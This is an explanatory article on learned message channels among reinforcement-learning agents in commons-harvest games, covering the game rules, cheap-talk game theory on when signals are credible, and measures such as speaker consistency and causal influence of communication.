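# Learned communication among reinforcement-learning agents that harvest a shared resource

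## What is a commons-harvest environment, and what does a message channel add?

A commons-harvest environment is a simulated orchard that several computer programs share while they learn by trial and error. Each program steers a figure around a grid and earns a point for every apple it reaches. Apples grow back only near other apples, so a patch that the group strips bare stays bare. Researchers use these orchards as a simplified model of what economists call common-pool resources, such as fisheries, pastures and groundwater basins. It is hard to keep anyone from using these resources, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. When they fail, it is usually because everyone takes too much, since nobody gains by holding back alone. This problem is called the tragedy of the commons.

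In some studies the programs can also send one another symbols. Nobody assigns the symbols a meaning beforehand, so any meaning they acquire, such as "I am leaving this patch alone", must come from the learning process. Whether this happens depends on what each program can see, what earns it reward, and when a symbol arrives.

### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them. It observes its surroundings, acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that tended to bring more reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In Harvest studies, the policy is a neural network that starts out close to random, with no built-in rule such as "spare the last apple."

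Agents count later rewards for less than immediate ones. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the agent learns to maximise the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, the discount factor, is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01. So early in a long game, even an agent that had learned its task perfectly would give little weight to the state of the orchard at the end.

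Each agent also sees only a window of the grid around itself, which researchers call partial observation. It cannot take an apple outside the window into account unless it remembers the apple or can infer from something else that the apple is there. Many of the networks therefore include an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next.

The agents usually learn independently. Each has its own network and its own reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Because those agents are also learning, a habit that worked a thousand games ago may fail now. Standard learning algorithms assume an environment whose behaviour doesn't change. Researchers use them anyway, and they often work, but without the guarantees that hold for a single learner.

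### The rules of Harvest and its variants

Later work descends from the version in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), which adapted a video game that behavioural scientists had played with human volunteers. Its central rule is that apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby. For every empty spot where an apple could grow, the game counts the apples within a radius of two squares. The probability that a new apple appears at each step is 0.1 if there are more than four, 0.05 if there are three or four, 0.01 if there are one or two, and zero if there are none. Each run, called an episode, lasts 1,000 steps, after which the orchard resets.

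The agent that picks an apple gets the whole reward, but the slower regrowth affects every agent that harvests there. An agent alone in the orchard has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but when others are present, it has a reason to eat that apple earlier because another agent may take it first.

Agents in this version can also fire a "time-out beam" that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly, but the target can't pick during those steps, and the shooter has spent time aiming.

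A year later, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaced the time-out with a loss of points, so an agent that is hit stays in the orchard. The paper called this game Harvest and paired it with Cleanup, where agents are tempted to contribute too little rather than take too much. In Cleanup, apple growth depends on a separate body of water that slowly fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and past a certain level they stop growing. Each episode begins just past that level, so some agent has to leave the orchard and clean before any can eat. Cleaning earns no reward by itself, and the agents that stay in the orchard collect the benefit.

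Hughes and colleagues also gave the definition by which both games count as sequential social dilemmas. These are games over many steps in which each agent can gain by acting selfishly, though all do better if all hold back. The definition sorts policies into cooperating and defecting ones. Each agent must get more reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than it would get by cooperating alone among defectors. There must also be a reason to defect, which can be "fear", "greed" or both. Fear means that defecting brings more reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many cooperate.

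Most of the later argument about messages begins with a study by Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018). *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* used Harvest and Cleanup and compared its scores directly with those of Hughes and colleagues. Its versions of the games presumably included the fining beam.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind test suite of more than 50 games, three of which are variants of Commons Harvest. In the Open variant, any agent can reach any patch. In Closed, the apples also fill rooms that one agent can defend by standing near the entrance and zapping anyone who comes. Partnership is like Closed, except that a room takes two defenders, who must trust each other to guard their door and to pick sparingly. The suite's main purpose is to test agents among strangers, so after training,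 some of the players are bots that the agents have never met, such as two visitors that pick without restraint.

| | Players | Effect of the beam | Chance per step that an apple regrows | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 12 in the experiments on exclusion | removes the target for 25 steps | 0.01 with 1–2 apples nearby, 0.05 with 3–4, 0.1 with more | 20 squares ahead, 10 to each side |
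| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | fines the target | rises with the number nearby | 15 × 15 squares |
| Melting Pot's Commons Harvest | 7 | removes the target for a while | 0.001 with 1 apple nearby, 0.005 with 2, 0.025 with 3 or more | 11 × 11 squares |

Because of these differences, scores from one version are a poor guide to scores in another. A thinned patch recovers far more slowly in Melting Pot than in the 2017 game. With a single apple left nearby, the average wait for another is 1,000 steps instead of 100.

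The rules that Agapiou and colleagues give for the three harvest games don't include messages. Players move, turn and zap. The closest thing elsewhere in the suite is in Fruit Market, a trading game where a player can offer a certain number of apples for a certain number of bananas, but the rules fix what an offer means, and the game carries out the trade when two offers match. Researchers who want to study learned messages in Commons Harvest have to add a message channel.

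### What agents do without messages

Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent learning Harvest on a small map came close to the best possible policy, which spares enough apples to keep the patch alive. Groups of agents instead went through phases that the researchers named naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and picked up whatever apples they bumped into. They gradually learned to head for dense patches and not to use the beam, which earned them nothing. The orchard stayed full because they were not yet skilled enough to empty it. In the second phase, they had improved enough to strip the trees by about the 500th step, and at the worst point the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500, the totals rose again, eventually to slightly above their starting level.

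The recovery came from the beam, which removes a rival for 25 steps. When apples are scarce, this leaves more for the agent that fires it. Agents learned to use the beam first when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful. With several agents out of play at any moment, apples could regrow fast enough to keep up with the harvest. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the final policies were much less sustainable.

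In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a small territory, kept the others out, and harvested there without exhausting the resource. It earned more than any of the other eleven, which stripped the rest of the map. When all agents could fire and walls made some regions easy to defend, incomes became more unequal.

The researchers needed more than a total score to follow all this, so they introduced four measures that much of the field still uses. Suppose N agents play for T steps, and Rᵢ is agent i's total reward.

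- Utility, or efficiency, is the sum of all the Rᵢ divided by T. Leave out the division and one has the collective return, the figure that studies of messages mostly report.
- Equality is 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣᵢRᵢ), which is one minus the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes. It equals 1 when all earn the same. For two agents with 30 apples and 10 apples it is 0.75.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their rewards. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500. If the group finishes the orchard by step 200, the measure cannot exceed 200.
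- Peacefulness is the average number of agents in play, that is, not in time-out. With twelve agents and three of them out at any given moment, it is 9.

In the mature phase, utility and sustainability rose while peacefulness fell. This is hard to call cooperation, because Perolat and colleagues estimated that late in training an agent got more reward from a policy that fires than from one that does not, whatever the others did. But the group's total reward would have been highest with seven agents that never fired. A rising collective return is therefore weak evidence that agents have learned to cooperate, since they may just be removing each other from the game.

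Group size also affects whether the harvest lasts. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained independent agents on Commons Harvest, starting with one agent and adding others one at a time, up to the usual seven. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and they repeated the procedure five times from different random starting points. Groups of two, three or four kept the orchard productive in all five repetitions, but with five, six or seven agents the harvest collapsed because they quickly ate everything and nothing could regrow.

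They give the textbook explanation. An agent that overpicks keeps the whole apple, but its share of the lost regrowth shrinks as the group grows, until it gains more than it loses by overpicking. The threshold fell between four and five agents, presumably because of this map and its regrowth odds, and may differ elsewhere. Small experiments can therefore mislead, since a channel tested on three agents might look helpful or useless in an orchard they would not have depleted anyway.

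The same team then had each agent give part of its reward to the others. They define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep while the group still does as well as a team with one common reward. A level of 1 means that agents can keep all of their reward without hurting the group, while the lowest possible level, one divided by the number of players, means that they must share all rewards equally. In Commons Harvest and two other Melting Pot games, exchanging rewards could move agents from selfish outcomes to ones that were good for the group. Agapiou and colleagues had similarly found that agents trained on a shared reward did best in the Open and Partnership variants.

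Experiments like these take a lot of computing time. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine such games, including the three harvest variants, to run on graphics processors. They report training at least 50 times faster than with a standard Melting Pot set-up on the same machine. The gain comes from running many copies in parallel. One copy of their Harvest is slower than the original, at about 1,200 steps per second against 3,700, but 4,096 copies together reach about 790,000.

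They also used the suite to check what sort of dilemma Harvest is. They mixed cooperating policies, taken from agents trained on a common reward, with defecting policies, taken from agents trained on their own reward, in different proportions. In the Open variant, a single defector severely harmed everyone else, typically by eating the last apple of a patch that the cooperators were sparing. Yet when all the others cooperated, an agent earned more by cooperating too, so the reason to defect was fear that others would.

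The result covers only the two kinds of policy they compared, and a cleverer defector might find a way to benefit. But if the result holds, messages could help. If an agent benefits from restraint only when the others also show restraint, it would gain from knowing beforehand whether they will.

### Adding the channel

People who share a fishery or an irrigation system bargain, complain and make promises about its use. Perolat and colleagues noted that their agents could do none of this. A message channel gives agents a very limited form of this ability.

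Jaques and colleagues used a design that resembles an earlier one from 2016 by Foerster and colleagues. At each step, every agent chooses an action and also chooses one symbol from a small fixed set. The game puts all the agents' symbols in a list and gives the list to every agent at the next step, along with that agent's view of the grid. Since each sender has its own place in the list, a listener can in principle learn to treat one sender differently from another.

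The network processes the picture in its image layers, then combines the result with the symbols at the LSTM. It then splits into two outputs, or heads. One head is the policy for moving, picking and firing, and it learns only from the environmental reward, which in practice comes from apples and fines. The other is the policy for choosing symbols. In the plain version, this head learns from the same reward. Jaques and colleagues also trained it with a social-influence reward, an extra reward for changing what other agents do.

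The rest of the game stays the same. A message can't make an apple grow or stop a beam. Sending one doesn't reduce the sender's reward or commit the sender to any action, which is what economists mean by cheap talk. Messages also carry little information. With four symbols, for example, each message carries at most two bits, far too little to describe what the sender sees.

Suppose two agents, A and B, share an orchard with Melting Pot's regrowth probabilities and a four-symbol message channel. At one step, A stands beside a cluster of three apples, while B approaches from the far side and cannot see A yet.

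A's network takes in A's view and the symbols from the previous step. It outputs probabilities for the actions, perhaps 70 per cent for stepping onto the nearest apple, and separate probabilities for the four symbols. The program draws one action and one symbol from these probabilities, in this case the step forward and symbol 3. A moves, earns one point, and the apple disappears. For an empty spot that had all three apples in reach, the chance of regrowth drops from 0.025 to 0.005 per step, so the average wait rises from 40 steps to 200.

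At the next step, B's input contains a 3 in A's place on the list. This may or may not change the probabilities that B's network assigns to its actions. If B eats one of the two remaining apples, the average wait for regrowth becomes 1,000 steps. If the last apple is eaten too, no more apples grow in that patch for the rest of the episode.

Early in training, the 3 means nothing, because A's symbols are close to random and B has not learned to respond to them. It gains meaning only if A starts to send it more often in some circumstances than in others and B starts to behave differently on receiving it.

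The one-step delay also limits what a symbol can usefully convey. A chooses its symbol and its move at the same time, so a symbol that announces that move reaches B after the move is over. B may still learn something from the symbol about ground that B cannot see. But to tell B what A is going to do, the symbol has to correspond to an action that A has not yet taken when B receives the symbol.

Agents can also inform each other without a channel, through their visible actions. Jaques and colleagues found a clear example in Cleanup, in an experiment where one agent received the influence reward and none could send message symbols. Most agents kept moving while they waited for apples, but this one moved only to go after an apple. Any agent watching it move could therefore infer that an apple had appeared, even outside the watcher's own window, and an agent at the river that saw it standing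 still could infer that there were no apples to return for. The researchers compared this to the dance honeybees use to direct each other to food, and reported a similar effect in Harvest.

Unlike sending a symbol through the channel, signaling by standing still uses up steps in which the agent could have been exploring. The experiment also made such signaling easier by giving the network the other agents' latest actions as an extra input, even when those agents were out of sight. In an orchard where agents already learn that much from one another's movements, a separate message channel has less to add, and an agent that ignores it may not be missing anything.

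## What could harvesters usefully tell each other, and when should a listener believe it?

A message channel can help only if it carries information the listener can use and has not already seen. In a shared orchard, four kinds of content could meet that condition.

- Facts about the resource, such as "apples remain in the north". Each agent sees only part of the map, so others often know something about the apples that it doesn't. In the Harvest game of Hughes and colleagues, for example, certain apples link one patch to the next, and a sustainable policy leaves them standing. An agent that sees only one side of such a link can't tell how much depends on it.
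- The sender's intention, such as "I will leave this patch". This tells others whether their own restraint would be wasted.
- Proposals for dividing space or turns, such as "you pick the north and I pick the south", or "you pick now and I pick next time".
- Threats and reports about others, such as "I will fire at anyone who strips this patch" or "C has just emptied the south".

If the agents have only a handful of symbols, each symbol would have to stand for a whole sentence. Suppose they have settled on a code, and B receives A's symbol for "apples remain in the north". B is a neural network, so it can believe the message only in the sense that it shifts its action probabilities as it would if the message were true. A can send a false message, so whether B should believe it depends on what A stands to gain.

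Economists have disagreed about how much such talk can achieve. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that it can help but does not reliably lead to good outcomes. A message affects what the sender and listener earn only if the listener acts on it. A sender therefore loses by misleading a listener whose interests are close enough to its own.

### Facts about the apples

Suppose that one of two patches holds apples, that either is equally likely, and that only agent A knows which. If agent B goes to the right one, both agents earn a point, as they might under a shared reward, so A has no reason to lie. Without a message, B guesses right half the time. A's message lets B choose correctly every time, which raises the average payoff from 0.5 to 1. The figures come from an example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a survey that matches concepts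 from game theory with those from reinforcement learning.

In Harvest, though, agents usually keep what they pick. If A is working the north patch alone, it gains when B stays away, whether the patch is full or nearly bare. A would send "the north is empty" in either case, so B learns nothing from the message. In Farrell and Rabin's version of this problem, a job applicant wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, so the employer learns nothing when she claims to have high ability.

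*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out a case between full agreement and full conflict. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In the orchard, let θ be how depleted a patch is, from 0 for full to 1 for bare, with every value equally likely. The sender, A, sees θ. The receiver, B, doesn't, and has to choose how far to hold back, y. B does best when y equals θ. A does best when B holds back slightly more, at θ + b, because A can pick some of what B leaves. Each loses the square of the distance between y and its own ideal, which is (y − θ)² for B and (y − θ − b)² for A.

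Exact reports can't last here. If B took A's figure at face value, A would add b to it. Once B learned to subtract b, A would add 2b, and so on. A vaguer report can last, such as one where b is 0.1 and A reports only whether depletion is below or above 0.3. B's best response is to hold back by the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If the true figure is 0.25, A would like B to hold back by 0.35. An honest report makes B hold back 0.20 too little, and an exaggerated one makes it hold back 0.30 too much, so A does better by reporting honestly. The same is true at every other level of depletion except exactly 0.3, where A does equally well either way.

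Both gain from even this much. B's average loss falls from 0.083 without any message to 0.031, and A's falls by the same amount.

A pair of policies like this is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing its own policy while the other keeps to its own. Sobel and Crawford showed that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium of such a game divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof, and the theorem stands. With the losses above, the number of intervals N must satisfy 2bN(N − 1) < 1. A gap of b = 0.05 between the agents' ideals allows up to three intervals, a gap of 0.1 allows up to two, and a gap of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the message carries no information.

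Garrido-Merchán concludes that a wider channel won't make agents with conflicting rewards more informative. At b = 0.1, even four symbols are more than A can use. He calls the bound a hard limit that no architecture can exceed, which seems too strong for Harvest. The theorem covers a single exchange between one sender and one receiver about one quantity. Harvesters meet repeatedly, so a sender may suffer later if B discovers that its report was false. His chapter on repeated games explains how remembering the past creates equilibria that a single meeting doesn't have.

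### Why ignoring every message is always an equilibrium

Even when honest reports would benefit both agents, the symbols they send may carry no information. If B ignores A's symbols, A's choice of symbol makes no difference, so A loses nothing by choosing at random. As long as A chooses at random, B is right to ignore the symbols. Neither agent can do better by changing alone. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Farrell and Rabin explain that every cheap-talk game has one.

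Farrell and Rabin also call babbling absurd in a case like the shared-reward one, provided that the players share a language. A person who hears "my ability is high" starts from the ordinary meaning and then asks why the speaker would want her to believe it. But agents in Harvest have no ordinary meaning to start from. Farrell and Rabin admit that babbling might look like the most reasonable outcome to someone who didn't know how people use language, and an untrained network is in roughly that position.

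For the same reason, whenever one code works, others would work just as well. The job applicant could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the employer understood her. With four symbols and two facts to report, A could assign a different symbol to each fact in twelve ways. Garrido-Merchán notes that two independent training runs generally produce incompatible codes.

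In his dictionary, babbling corresponds to a reinforcement-learning channel that the agents ignore. Adding a channel never removes an equilibrium of the original game, because the agents can keep playing as before and treat the symbols as noise. He infers that a training run that ends with an unused channel has correctly converged to an equilibrium of its game, and that the fix is to steer the agents toward a better equilibrium, which a larger channel wouldn't do.

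His own later chapter gives reasons to doubt the part about convergence. He notes that agents learning side by side lack convergence guarantees, and he cites a 2003 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell. It shows that, within a broad class of learning rules that use only an agent's own payoffs and the observed play of others, none reaches an equilibrium in every game. An unused channel may therefore be a babbling equilibrium, or the agents may not have reached an equilibrium when the researchers stopped training. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether any agent could still gain by changing its policy. The same doubt applies to his claim that a non-equilibrium code won't survive training.

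### "I will wait" and "I go north"

A sender can change its mind about a plan after announcing it, which it can't do with a fact. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to a stated intention. It is self-signaling if the sender wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not when it is false. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the sender does best by carrying it out. A message that passes both seems highly credible to them.

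Consider two harvesters beside a thin patch. Each can wait for it to recover or take what is there.

| Payoffs to A, B | B waits | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A takes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which selfish choices leave both players worse off. Before they move, A sends "I will wait". If B believes it and waits, A gets 4 by taking and only 3 by keeping its word, so the message isn't self-committing. It isn't self-signaling either, because A has the same reason to send it whether or not it is true. B's waiting raises A's payoff by 3 points in both cases, from 0 to 3 if A waits and from 1 to 4 if A takes. Even if B were certain that A would wait, B would do better by taking.

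Now let the harvesters stand between two full patches, each big enough for one of them.

| Payoffs to A, B | B goes north | B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| A goes north | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| A goes south | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

If each harvester picks a direction at random, they average 2. Suppose A sends "I go north". If B believes it, B goes south, and A then gets 3 by going north or 1 by going south too. If A planned to go south, it would lose by sending the message, because B would go south as well. The message therefore passes both tests, and B should believe it.

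When both agents speak at once, as they do in the channel that Jaques and colleagues used, both may announce "north", and then neither has learned where to go. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a sidewalk who keep stepping to the same side. More talk solves the problem when the patches are equal. Suppose the agents name patches at random until they differ, and pick a direction at random if they still match after k rounds. Their average payoff is then 3 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 2.5 with one round and about 2.94 with four. Four rounds would take about four steps of a 1,000-step episode.

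Coordination is harder when the patches are unequal. Suppose the agent in the north gets 4 and the agent in the south gets 2 when they separate, and each gets 1 when they meet. Each then has a reason to announce "north" and refuse to switch. Farrell and Rabin cite a result of Rabin's that, with enough rounds of talk, each player in every plausible equilibrium can expect at least what it would get by letting the other choose, which here is 2. If the agents face the choice repeatedly, one could propose taking turns in the north, which would give each of them 3 on average. Perolat and colleagues built a map with four walled regions, one of which had denser apples that regrew faster. The agent that did best early in training kept its lead.

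### Which of these games is Harvest?

Parts of Harvest resemble each of these games. At the start of an episode, when several patches are full and the agents have not yet spread out, the agents face something like the two-patch game. The channel's one-step delay does little harm at this stage because walking across the map takes many steps, so a symbol about the walk still arrives in time to be useful. But if there are more agents than patches, some agents have to share a patch.

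Once agents share a patch and have thinned it out, their situation is closer to the waiting game. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot refills in an average of 20 steps with three apples nearby, 50 with two, and 200 with one. According to Perolat and colleagues, the usual prediction for such resources is that an agent does better by taking than by holding back, whatever the state of the stock. A promise to stay in the south is credible while the south is full, but less so once its patch has thinned and the north still has apples.

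The dilemma looks milder when whole policies are measured. Hughes and colleagues note that players in a prisoner's dilemma have two reasons to defect, fear and greed. Guo and colleagues found only fear in the Open variant of Commons Harvest. The waiting game shows this pattern if the lone taker's payoff is lowered from 4 to 2. Waiting is then the best reply to waiting, and taking is still the best reply to taking. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone.

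In a stag hunt, "I will wait" is self-committing, because an agent that expects the other to wait gets 3 by waiting and 2 by taking. But it isn't self-signaling, because an agent that plans to take also gains by sending it, getting 2 if the other waits and 1 if the other takes. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes the message worthless. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal, at least when players can understand each other from the start. Aumann's worry seems more serious for agents that have to learn what a symbol means from how others use it, because takers have a reason to copy whatever symbol the waiters send.

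### What changes when the game repeats

Harvesters don't meet only once. Suppose A and B play the original waiting game over and over, with no last round, and each counts the next round's payoff at γ times the present one. Let both follow the rule "wait until the other takes, then take forever". If both keep to it, each earns 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − γ). An agent that takes in the first round gets 4, and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Waiting is at least as good when

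3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, or γ ≥ 1/3. At γ = 0.2, waiting earns 3.75 and taking earns 4.25. At γ = 0.5, waiting earns 6 and taking earns 5. The threat works because taking is the best reply to an agent that takes, so carrying out the threat is in an agent's own interest.

Permanent punishment isn't essential. Under tit-for-tat, where each agent copies the other's last move, the threshold for these payoffs is also 1/3.

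Agents with a discount factor of 0.99 per step easily meet the threshold of 1/3 per round. Even if one round of the waiting game took 109 steps of Harvest, their discount factor per round would be just above 1/3. So impatience needn't rule out restraint, as long as others retaliate within about a hundred steps.

Taking in every round remains an equilibrium too, so talk could help the agents settle on the better one. Farrell and Rabin discuss a close parallel, in which one of two competing firms says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The proposal is self-committing if the firms are patient enough, but it isn't self-signaling, because a firm that means to cheat also gains if its rival cuts output for one period. In the repeated waiting game, that gain is a one-time 3 points. But at γ = 0.99, an agent whose partner has accepted the proposal earns 300 by keeping to it and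 103 by cheating. A listener therefore has some reason to trust the proposal if it can assume that the sender has learned that keeping to it earns more in the long run. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found more joint cooperation when language models exchanged a sentence before each round of repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, though these models already shared a language.

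Harvest differs from the endless two-player game in ways that affect this argument. If both players know which round is the last, they will take in that round, since no retaliation can follow. They then have no reason to wait in the round before, and the same reasoning removes the threat from every earlier round. Harvest episodes do end, but an agent that sees only its part of the grid can't tell exactly when. Retaliation also requires memory, which an LSTM can supply. Punishing an agent by taking in every later round can kill the patch permanently, and it hurts the agents that waited as well as the one that didn't.

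### Threats and reports about others

The beam lets agents punish more selectively. In the Harvest of Hughes and colleagues, an agent that is hit loses 50 points and the shooter loses 1. Farrell and Rabin note that a proposal to cooperate becomes self-signaling if a cheat would end up sufficiently worse off than if nobody had cooperated. A 50-point fine would far outweigh a 3-point gain from lying, but only if some agent imposes it. After C has eaten the last apple, A would lose a point by firing and wouldn't bring the apple back. A's threat, "I will fire at anyone who strips this patch", is therefore credible only if A expects to gain later from C's restraint or has some other motive to fire.

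Hughes and colleagues gave agents such a motive by adding a penalty whenever they earned less than others. One such agent among five was enough to make the harvest more sustainable, because it fined the heavy pickers. But every hit destroys 51 points, so the fines used up a huge part of the group's reward. If the pickers had believed a threat beforehand, they could have picked less without those losses. In that version of the game, a credible threat might be worth more to the group than any report about apples.

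The time-out beam of Perolat and colleagues lets an agent remove a rival. When apples are scarce, this benefits the shooter directly, so others should believe a threat to fire. But they can't rely on the implied promise that the shooter will spare anyone who holds back, and an agent that expects to be hit either way gains nothing by holding back.

Agents also need to know whom to punish. A bare patch shows that someone took too much, but not who. Garrido-Merchán points out that when players get only a noisy signal of what others did, any rule for punishing must sometimes hit an innocent player. A message from A to B such as "C has just emptied the south" could identify the culprit. But where the beam removes its target, A gains from C's absence whether or not C is guilty, so B has little reason to trust the accusation. B can walk south to see whether the patch is bare, but can't tell from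 that who picked the apples.

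## How can one tell whether a learned message is informative and heeded?

A researcher watching a trained group sees only the symbols agents send and the moves they make. The usual check is to train one group with a message channel and another without, and compare how many apples they collect. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found that every paper they surveyed relied on reward or task success in a similar way. They accept a higher return as sufficient evidence that agents are using the channel, though they think it too coarse to show how. In Harvest, however, a higher return seems insufficient even to show that agents are using the channel.

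### What a channel adds besides messages

A communication channel gives each agent's network more inputs, more parameters and an extra output head. Training that head also changes the layers it shares with the action policy. Any of these changes can raise the return even if no information passes between agents.

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of training from the effect of messages. In a game where four agents hunt prey on a grid, the researchers trained agents to describe where they saw prey in a simple language of compass directions. Agents that learned the language but never sent a message still did better than agents with neither the language nor a channel. Jaques and colleagues saw something similar. Agents with the extra task of predicting one another's actions collected more reward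 than plain agents, even when they earned nothing for influence. In both cases the extra task probably taught the network to pick out more useful features of its surroundings. A channel that learns only from reward may bring less of this benefit, but comparing returns can't show how much.

In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues found that the collective return is very high when one agent fails to learn to pick apples, because one fewer agent is then harvesting the orchard. They left such runs out of their results. With only five runs per condition, a single such run could make a useless channel look helpful.

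Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, measured how much of the gain from a channel depends on what the messages contain. They studied language models that pass one another internal numerical states instead of text. On a set of 60 competition mathematics problems, adding the channel raised one model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. When the receiver got a message that the sender had produced for a different problem, 8.33 of those points remained, so only 6.67 depended on the right content. The exact split is uncertain, because the sample was small and the 95 per cent interval for the content's share ran from 0.42 to 12.5 points. On easier arithmetic problems, having any message at all lowered accuracy by 6.17 points and having the right one raised it by 5.17, for a net change of −1 point. An unchanged return therefore doesn't prove that messages are uninformative.

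A fairer comparison for Harvest would give both groups a channel but, throughout training, replace every symbol one group receives with a random one. The two groups would then have the same networks, inputs and training signals, and differ only in whether the symbols they receive depend on the sender. The random symbols should be drawn separately for each listener. If all listeners received the same random symbol, they could use it to take turns, with some harvesting when it is 3 and others when it is 5, even though it carries no information from any sender.

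Returns alone do not show what the messages convey or which agents respond to them. Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signaling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if a message it receives changes its behavior.

### Matching symbols with actions

Most measures of signaling use mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The best known is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's symbol m and its own action a:

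SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is how often action a and symbol m occur together, and p(a) and p(m) are how often each occurs overall. If the action and symbol are unrelated, p(a, m) equals p(a) p(m), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

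Jaques and colleagues introduced the measure in a different form, scaled from 0 to 1. Let H be entropy, the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, and H_max its largest possible value. For each symbol m, they compute 1 − H(a | m)/H_max, which is high when the symbol nearly always goes with one action a. They do the same for each action and the symbols that go with it, and weight the two halves equally. This scaled version can disagree with mutual information. An agent that always steps forward and always sends a 3 has a mutual information of zero, because a listener could predict its action without the symbol. On the scaled version it scores 1, at least if one counts only the symbols and actions that occur.

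Speaker consistency detects only messages about the sender's present or next action, so it misses others, such as a report that the north has no resource left. It also can't show whether any agent heeds the messages.

Instantaneous coordination was meant to fill that gap. It uses the same formula, but a is another agent's action at the next step, so for sender A and listener B it is I(mₜᴬ; aₜ₊₁ᴮ). Jaques and colleagues averaged over all steps and reported the highest value for any pair of agents. Five agents make twenty sender-listener pairs, and the highest of twenty noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the score needs to be compared with the score from random symbols.

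The measure can be zero even when B responds to every message. Suppose that after a 3, B picks when a patch is full and holds back when it is thin, and that after a 5, B does the reverse. If the patch is full half the time, B picks half the time after either symbol, so the score is zero. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example with random payoffs.

### A shared view can look like listening

A high score is not sufficient evidence of listening. For example, a patch may be full half the time and bare half the time. Agent A sends a 3 when it is full and a 1 when it is bare. At the next step, agent B harvests if the patch is full and walks on if it is bare. B's actions would match A's messages even if B ignored the messages and responded only to the patch.

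| | B harvests | B walks on |
|---|---|---|
| A sent 3 | ½ | 0 |
| A sent 1 | 0 | ½ |

Each symbol and each action has a probability of ½. The two symbol-action pairs that occur each contribute ½ × log₂[½ / (½ × ½)] = ½, so the mutual information between the symbol and B's action is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. But if B can see the patch and acts on what it sees, replacing every 3 with a 1 would not change B's actions.

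A listener that cannot see the patch and relies on the symbol would produce the same table. Comparing only moments when B had the same view doesn't tell the two apart, because A has always sent a 3 when B sees a full patch. The symbol never varies in those moments, so the data can't show how B would respond to a different one. B might even see the patch and still go by the symbol. To find out, the researcher has to send B a symbol that disagrees with the patch, by delivering a 1 while the patch is full.

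The causal influence of communication, or CIC, is built on this kind of intervention. Lowe and colleagues proposed it as a measure of listening, while Jaques and colleagues independently developed a variant that they also used as a reward. The researcher freezes a situation in which B observes o, feeds B's network each possible symbol in turn, and records its action probabilities p(a | o, m). The influence in that situation is

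Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a | o, m) log [p(a | o, m) / p(a | o)]

where p(a | o) is B's average policy over the symbols, weighted by p(m). CIC is the average of this figure over many situations. If B ignores the symbols, p(a | o, m) is the same for all of them and the result is zero. If B harvests with probability 0.9 after a 3 and 0.1 after a 1, and the two symbols have equal weight, it is 0.53 bits. In Harvest, the researcher must also hold B's LSTM memory fixed, because an earlier event may have affected both B's plans and A's symbol.

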